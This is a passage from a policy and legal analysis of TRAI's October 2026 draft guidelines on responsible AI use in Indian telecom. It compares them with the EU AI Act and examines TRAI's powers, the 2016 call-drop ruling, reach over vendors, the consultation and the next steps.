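The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the "provider", which develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses it. In the fraud example, the vendor would be the provider and the operator would be the deployer. The table shows the main duties for high-risk systems. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly note on the Act, lists most of the providers' duties.

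| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manages risks, checks data quality, tests the system and documents it | Follows the instructions and checks any input data it controls |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns trained people with authority to act |
| Logs | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
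| Serious incidents | Reports to the authorities | Tells the provider at once, then the authorities |

An operator that deploys an AI system takes on the duties of a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, sells one under its own name, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original vendor must then give the operator the information it needs. This is a sensible way to deal with TRAI's "combination" of bought and in-house AI, because responsibility for the design passes to the company that changed it.

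The EU AI Act also covers vendors outside Europe, because it applies to any provider that puts systems on the EU market (text published by the research project ETO). TRAI's draft places its duties on operators, and TRAI's power over vendors is a separate legal question.

In the fraud example, these duties would give the operator some of what it otherwise has to negotiate for. The vendor would have to document the model, explain its limits and monitor its performance after the sale. A small provider would get the same documents as Jio without asking, which is the clearest advantage of the EU's approach over the Indian rule.

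But the division applies only to systems that the Act counts as high-risk, and that list covers little of telecom. It includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, which the Act describes as systems that protect the infrastructure itself or people's health and safety. Software that shifts a stadium crowd's network traffic mainly improves service, so it may well fall outside the list. A filter that blocks suspected fraudsters' phones does not clearly fit any category either, whereas TRAI's rule would cover both systems.

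The main duties for standalone high-risk systems also do not start until December 2027. Until then, a European operator harmed by a vendor's update depends largely on its contract, as an Indian one does. Since August 2025, however, developers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to companies that build on those models.

The Act also does not specify who compensates customers. A separate EU directive on defective products, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a faulty update. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not a week without phone service. A European clinic cut off by a fraud filter would have to claim under its contract with the operator or under national law.

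## Legal force, public comments and the position in December 2026

The legal form of the final text determines whether operators would have to follow any of these provisions. TRAI calls the draft "guidelines", but the TRAI Act, the 1997 law that created the regulator, does not list issuing guidelines among TRAI's powers. Even so, press accounts describe nearly every provision as a requirement for operators.

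### What each kind of TRAI document can do

Section 11 of *The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India Act, 1997* (India Code, 1997, text as of November 2025) separates advice from regulation. TRAI advises the government on subjects such as licence terms and new technology. It also regulates operators directly, for example by enforcing licence terms and setting service quality standards. *TRAI and The Regulatory Architecture*, a booklet by the law firm Bhatt & Joshi Associates, also distinguishes recommendations from binding regulations, orders and directions.

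| Document | Addressed to | Binding? | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The government | No | The 2023 proposal for AIDAI |
| Regulation | Mainly operators | Yes | The complaint rules amended in November 2026 |
| Direction | Operators | Yes | The February 2026 order to run AI-based spam detection |
| Guidelines | Operators | Not by themselves | The October 2026 draft |

The government can reject a recommendation, but it must first send it back to TRAI, which has 15 days to respond. The Act sets no deadline for the government's final decision, so a proposal like AIDAI can stay under review for years.

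TRAI makes regulations under section 36 of the TRAI Act. They must be consistent with the Act and serve its purposes, and they go before Parliament, which can change or cancel them.

Directions are quicker but cover less. According to LawX's *Section 13 of The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India Act, 1997* (1997), TRAI can issue them only to service providers and only on its regulatory functions. Service quality is one of those functions, so TRAI could direct an operator to fix a traffic model that causes dropped calls, but it would have more trouble directing how the operator stores the model's training data.

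The Act has no penalty for ignoring guidelines. In 1997, Parliament set the fine for violating a direction at up to ₹1 lakh, or ₹2 lakh for a repeat offence, plus up to ₹2 lakh for each day the violation continues. TRAI cannot impose this fine and has to take the operator to court. Regulations can include their own charges, which TRAI calls "financial disincentives". Since 2024, the maximum charge for missing a service-quality standard has been ₹10 lakh.

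These fines are small for a large operator. In the earlier example of a hidden AI incident, the penalty had to exceed ₹5 crore before reporting the incident was cheaper than hiding it. A fine of ₹1 lakh is one five-hundredth of that. A court could reach ₹5 crore only by treating the failure to report as a violation that had continued for about 250 days.

DoT can impose larger penalties. If it wrote the AI duties into the terms of operators' authorisations, an operator could face a penalty of up to ₹5 crore for a severe breach under the Telecommunications Act.

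### Mandatory wording under an advisory title

Press accounts do not identify the section of the TRAI Act under which TRAI would issue the guidelines. Free Press Journal calls the draft a "regulatory framework" and reports that its proposals are not yet binding, which suggests that they will be. The official statement carried by Prokerala describes the guidelines in milder terms, as a way to make AI use in telecom consistent and responsible and to increase clarity, predictability and accountability, which non-binding advice could also do.

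TRAI probably chose the word "guidelines" deliberately. When it proposed in March that operators disconnect callers flagged by AI, it drafted an amendment to its regulations, PSU Watch reported. Guidelines are easier to revise than regulations, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. They also match the national guidelines, which are voluntary.

Indian courts give more weight to the legal power used to issue a document than to its title. In a 1989 ruling on guidelines for issuing company securities, the Supreme Court said that guidelines are only advisory and that departing from them can be justified. However, banks must obey many Reserve Bank documents with similar titles, because banking law lets the Reserve Bank issue binding directions. TRAI could likewise attach its guidelines to a direction under section 13. Unless TRAI does something like this, an operator that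 never set up an AI committee would probably not be breaking the law.

Advisory guidelines could still affect operators. A consumer court might use them to judge whether an operator had taken reasonable care with a fraud filter. Operators might also follow them to stay on good terms with a regulator that decides many other matters affecting their business.

TRAI already has a strong power under section 12 to order any service provider to supply information or explain its affairs in writing, and to appoint people to investigate. Without any new rule, it could demand a list of an operator's AI systems or an explanation of a particular outage. But TRAI has to know what to ask for, and it would be unlikely to ask about a model that gives one village slow internet if nobody outside the company knew the model existed.

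### How operators overturned the call-drop rule

TRAI has lost a major case over a binding rule before. In 2015, customers were complaining about dropped calls. TRAI's service-quality standard allowed an operator to drop an average of 2 per cent of calls over a month, and most operators met it, but TRAI decided that customers should get compensation anyway.

TRAI's new regulation, published on 16 October 2015, was to apply from January 2016. An operator would credit the caller one rupee for each call dropped for a reason within its network, up to three calls a day, and send the caller a message about the credit within four hours. TRAI called this "notional compensation" because the real loss from a dropped call varies from person to person (Nariman, 2016, *Cellular Operators Association of India v. Telecom Regulatory Authority of India*).

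The operators challenged the regulation in the Delhi High Court. The telecom tribunal hears appeals against directions but cannot strike down regulations. The operators argued that TRAI was punishing them when they were not at fault, had no power to add a penalty to their licences, and had not been transparent. They also said many dropped calls were beyond their control, partly because city authorities were closing tower sites.

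The High Court upheld the regulation in February 2016. It reasoned that the 2 per cent standard measured the whole network, while the credit compensated individuals, so the two could coexist. The Supreme Court disagreed and struck the regulation down on 11 May.

The Court held that TRAI had exceeded its powers. TRAI had justified the credit under its functions of enforcing licence terms and setting service quality standards, but the Court found that the credit did neither.

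The Court also found the regulation arbitrary. According to SCC Online, a legal news service, the Court could not accept the High Court's distinction between the network and the individual. Under the regulation, a hypothetical operator that carried 10 million calls a day and dropped 1 per cent of them would be well within the standard but would still owe its customers up to ₹1 lakh a day.

The Court also relied on a technical paper, published four weeks after the regulation, in which TRAI attributed 36.9 per cent of dropped calls to consumers themselves. According to India Environment Portal's *Judgement of the Supreme Court of India regarding call drop compensation* (2016), the Court therefore found it unreasonable to impose a strict penalty that assumed the operator was always at fault, and said the penalty could give a windfall to a customer who had caused the problem.

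This is the least convincing part of the judgment. The regulation already defined a dropped call as one cut off by a cause within the operator's network, which seems to exclude many faults on the customer's side. But the Court refused to read the regulation as applying only when the operator was at fault. According to the Supreme Court Cases headnote to *Cellular Operators Association of India v. Telecom Regulatory Authority of India*, it thought this would mean adding words that TRAI had not written.

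The Court also based its decision on TRAI's process, and Law and Other Things' *Supreme Court on Pre-Legislative Consultation* (2016) considers the case important for public consultation generally. Section 11(4) of the Act requires TRAI to be transparent. TRAI had consulted widely, receiving comments from 11 mobile operators and 518 individual consumers, among others, and holding an open discussion. But its explanation mostly recorded the operators' objections and then announced a conclusion reached "after a careful analysis", while the Court wanted reasons that answered those objections.

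### What the judgment means for AI duties

A duty to record and report AI incidents would be much easier to defend than the call-drop credit, because it doesn't assume the operator was at fault or require a payment. TRAI could also link it to service quality, since a standard is hard to enforce without knowing why service fails.

The rule on vendors' AI is more vulnerable to legal challenge. The 2016 call-drop judgment is no obstacle if being accountable means explaining a failure and restoring customers' service. But an operator would naturally cite the judgment if TRAI charged it ₹1,000 for every customer whom a filter wrongly blocked, whatever the cause. In the earlier example of a vendor's remote update, the operator would owe ₹81 lakh for the 8,100 customers left waiting, even though nobody had told it about the update.

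A court would be more likely to accept a charge if an operator could avoid it by showing it had taken sensible precautions. The operator in the example would probably still have to pay, because it had not limited how many numbers the filter could block in a day.

Another danger is conflict with TRAI's existing standards. If TRAI charged operators for each call dropped by AI, an operator whose AI dropped 1 per cent of calls would pay, while an operator without AI that dropped 1.9 per cent would not. TRAI would find it hard to explain to a judge why only the operator with better service had to pay.

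In the 2016 case, the court did not have to decide whether TRAI can make rules on telecom companies' board policies and committees. The Act does not list a company's internal organisation among TRAI's regulatory functions. TRAI could argue that a committee protects service quality, an argument that is plausible for software that manages network traffic but weaker for a chatbot that explains phone bills.

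TRAI can still require compensation in some cases despite the judgment. TRAI's service-quality rules now give customers a rebate after a district-wide outage of more than 24 hours. This duty is much narrower than paying for every dropped call, and it does not penalise an operator for ordinary faults that the standards allow.

Keeping the guidelines advisory would make a legal challenge less likely, since operators could decline to follow them. But if TRAI punished operators for ignoring them, the operators could argue that the guidelines were in effect a regulation, and that TRAI had not followed the procedure for making one.

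### Whether TRAI can reach vendors

TRAI's powers to demand information and issue directions apply to "service providers", which the Act defines as licensees and the government when it provides telecom services. A company that sells an operator a traffic model is neither, so TRAI could not order it to hand over test results or report a fault.

TRAI can influence vendors through the operators that buy from them. For example, it could direct operators to use fraud filters only if the vendor gives notice of updates. It can also advise the government on the type of equipment operators should use, although the government doesn't have to take the advice.

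Even some operators covered by the draft may be outside these powers. In the November 2025 text of the Act, a licensee is a company licensed under the old Telegraph Act to provide public telecom services, but the draft also covers companies authorised under the 2023 Telecommunications Act. This difference is probably not serious, because Indian courts generally read a reference to a repealed law as a reference to its replacement. Companies that only build or maintain networks are a harder case, since they may not provide public services. TRAI should state which power it is using to cover them.

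The other authorities can do some of what TRAI can't. The table applies their powers to the remote update that blocked honest customers.

| Authority | Whom it can compel | What it could do about the update |
|---|---|---|
| TRAI | Operators | Demand an explanation and order the operator to restore service |
| DoT | Operators directly, vendors through controls on equipment | Penalise a breach of the operator's authorisation |
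| CERT-In | Companies in general, including vendors | Require a report if there were signs of an attack |
| MeitY | Technology companies covered by the Information Technology Act | Propose legal duties for AI developers |

DoT has the most influence over equipment makers. Since June 2021, the government has allowed operators to connect new equipment only from sources it has approved as trusted. DoT could in principle add tests for the AI inside the equipment, as Agarwal and Nene suggested. Such tests would not help much with a model that runs on a vendor's own computers and changes every week.

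CERT-In is part of MeitY, so one ministry could coordinate CERT-In's reporting rules with a future AI law. If TRAI could not agree with MeitY or DoT, the government could settle the matter under section 25 of the TRAI Act, which lets it give TRAI binding directions on policy questions.

A 2018 Supreme Court ruling is also a precedent for deciding which authority goes first. Jio had accused its rivals of denying it enough connections between their networks, and the competition regulator had opened an investigation. The Court held that TRAI should first decide the technical telecom questions. A court might take the same approach to a disputed AI failure, but engineers dealing with an outage would still have to meet CERT-In's six-hour deadline before TRAI had decided what happened.

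### The consultation closed with no public responses

TRAI published the draft on its website on 30 October, according to The Indian Awaaz's *TRAI issues draft guidelines to seek inputs on responsible use of AI* (2026). Anyone could comment by writing to a TRAI adviser, Akhilesh Kumar Trivedi, by 27 November. Four weeks is not very long for a small internet provider to work out what the draft would require, though TRAI allowed only 17 days for first comments on call drops.

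The comment period on the AI draft seems to have closed on time, as no extension had been reported by early December. Extensions are common, and TRAI announced two for other consultations in April and May 2026, including one on draft consumer protection rules.

No submissions had become public by then either, so it is not known whether Jio, Airtel, Vodafone Idea, BSNL or their association, COAI, support the draft, or what vendors, consumer organisations and digital rights groups think of it. Jio's opposition in 2022 to a new AI regulator is a poor guide to its view of this draft, because the draft creates no regulator and the technology has changed greatly since.

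COAI's members had already heard the main ideas in a September speech by TRAI's chairman, which The Pioneer reported. Their reaction to the speech is not public.

TRAI promised in its earlier AI consultation paper, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2022), to publish comments and counter-comments on its website. It should do the same now. Publication would let consumer groups check operators' claims about cost and operators answer complaints about their filters. It would also make it easier to see whether TRAI had dealt with the serious objections, which it failed to do in 2015.

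Little commentary on the draft has been published. *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026), a legal article that appeared three days before the deadline, presents the draft as a roadmap for AI governance in India.

Baburajan writes in the trade press that the draft could require companies to spend more on risk management, internal audits, cybersecurity and staff training. Senior managers would also need to know how AI affects the network and customers, and could no longer leave it to the engineering or IT department. Baburajan thinks the draft could encourage operators to keep inventories of their AI systems, which would partly make up for the lack of a reported duty to do so.

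Neither Baburajan nor TRAI estimates the extra spending, though operators could easily supply the numbers for a rough estimate. To illustrate with invented numbers, a large operator with 200 AI systems, each needing three 40-hour assessments, would need 24,000 hours of work, or about 13 full-time employees for a year. A small provider with four systems would need 480 hours, about a quarter of one employee's year.

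An official cost estimate would strengthen TRAI's legal position. The TRAI Act does not seem to require one, but if TRAI ignored evidence from small providers that they could not afford the duties, those providers would have an argument much like the one that succeeded in 2016.

### The steps that remain

As of early December 2026 the draft had no legal force, and TRAI had set no date for a decision, as EconoTimes notes. Several steps remain before operators have definite duties:

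1. *Comments.* TRAI reads the submissions and may publish them. It may also hold an open discussion, as it did before the call-drop rule and the 2023 AI recommendations.
2. *Missing details.* It defines the severity levels, the reporting deadlines and the form for reports.
3. *Legal form.* It decides whether to issue advice, a direction, a regulation or some combination.
4. *Final text.* It publishes the result, preferably with reasons and a start date that gives operators time to review the AI they already use.
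5. *Action by others.* If TRAI wants the duties in operators' authorisations, DoT has to put them there. A regulation would have to go before Parliament.

The third step deserves the most attention. TRAI should make the reporting of serious incidents binding, because voluntary reporting would mainly burden honest companies, and leave most internal arrangements as guidelines. Committee membership and the contents of board policies matter less, and companies of different sizes may reasonably handle them differently.

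A separate regulation for reporting would also be easier to defend in court. If operators challenged it, the dispute would be about a limited duty closely connected to service quality, and the ruling would not affect the rest of the guidelines.

TRAI's past timing gives only a rough idea of when a final text might appear. It issued its latest complaint rules nearly five months after comments closed, and a similar gap would put the final AI text in April 2027. The 2023 AI recommendations took more than eight months, which would mean August 2027. TRAI finished the call-drop rule 18 days after the last date for counter-comments, but it is unlikely to want to follow that example.

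MeitY's work on an AI law could also affect the timing. TRAI could wait to see whether the ministry's overdue consultation paper proposes its own definition of an AI incident. Publishing the telecom rules first and changing the definition later would be better, because operators could start keeping records in the meantime.
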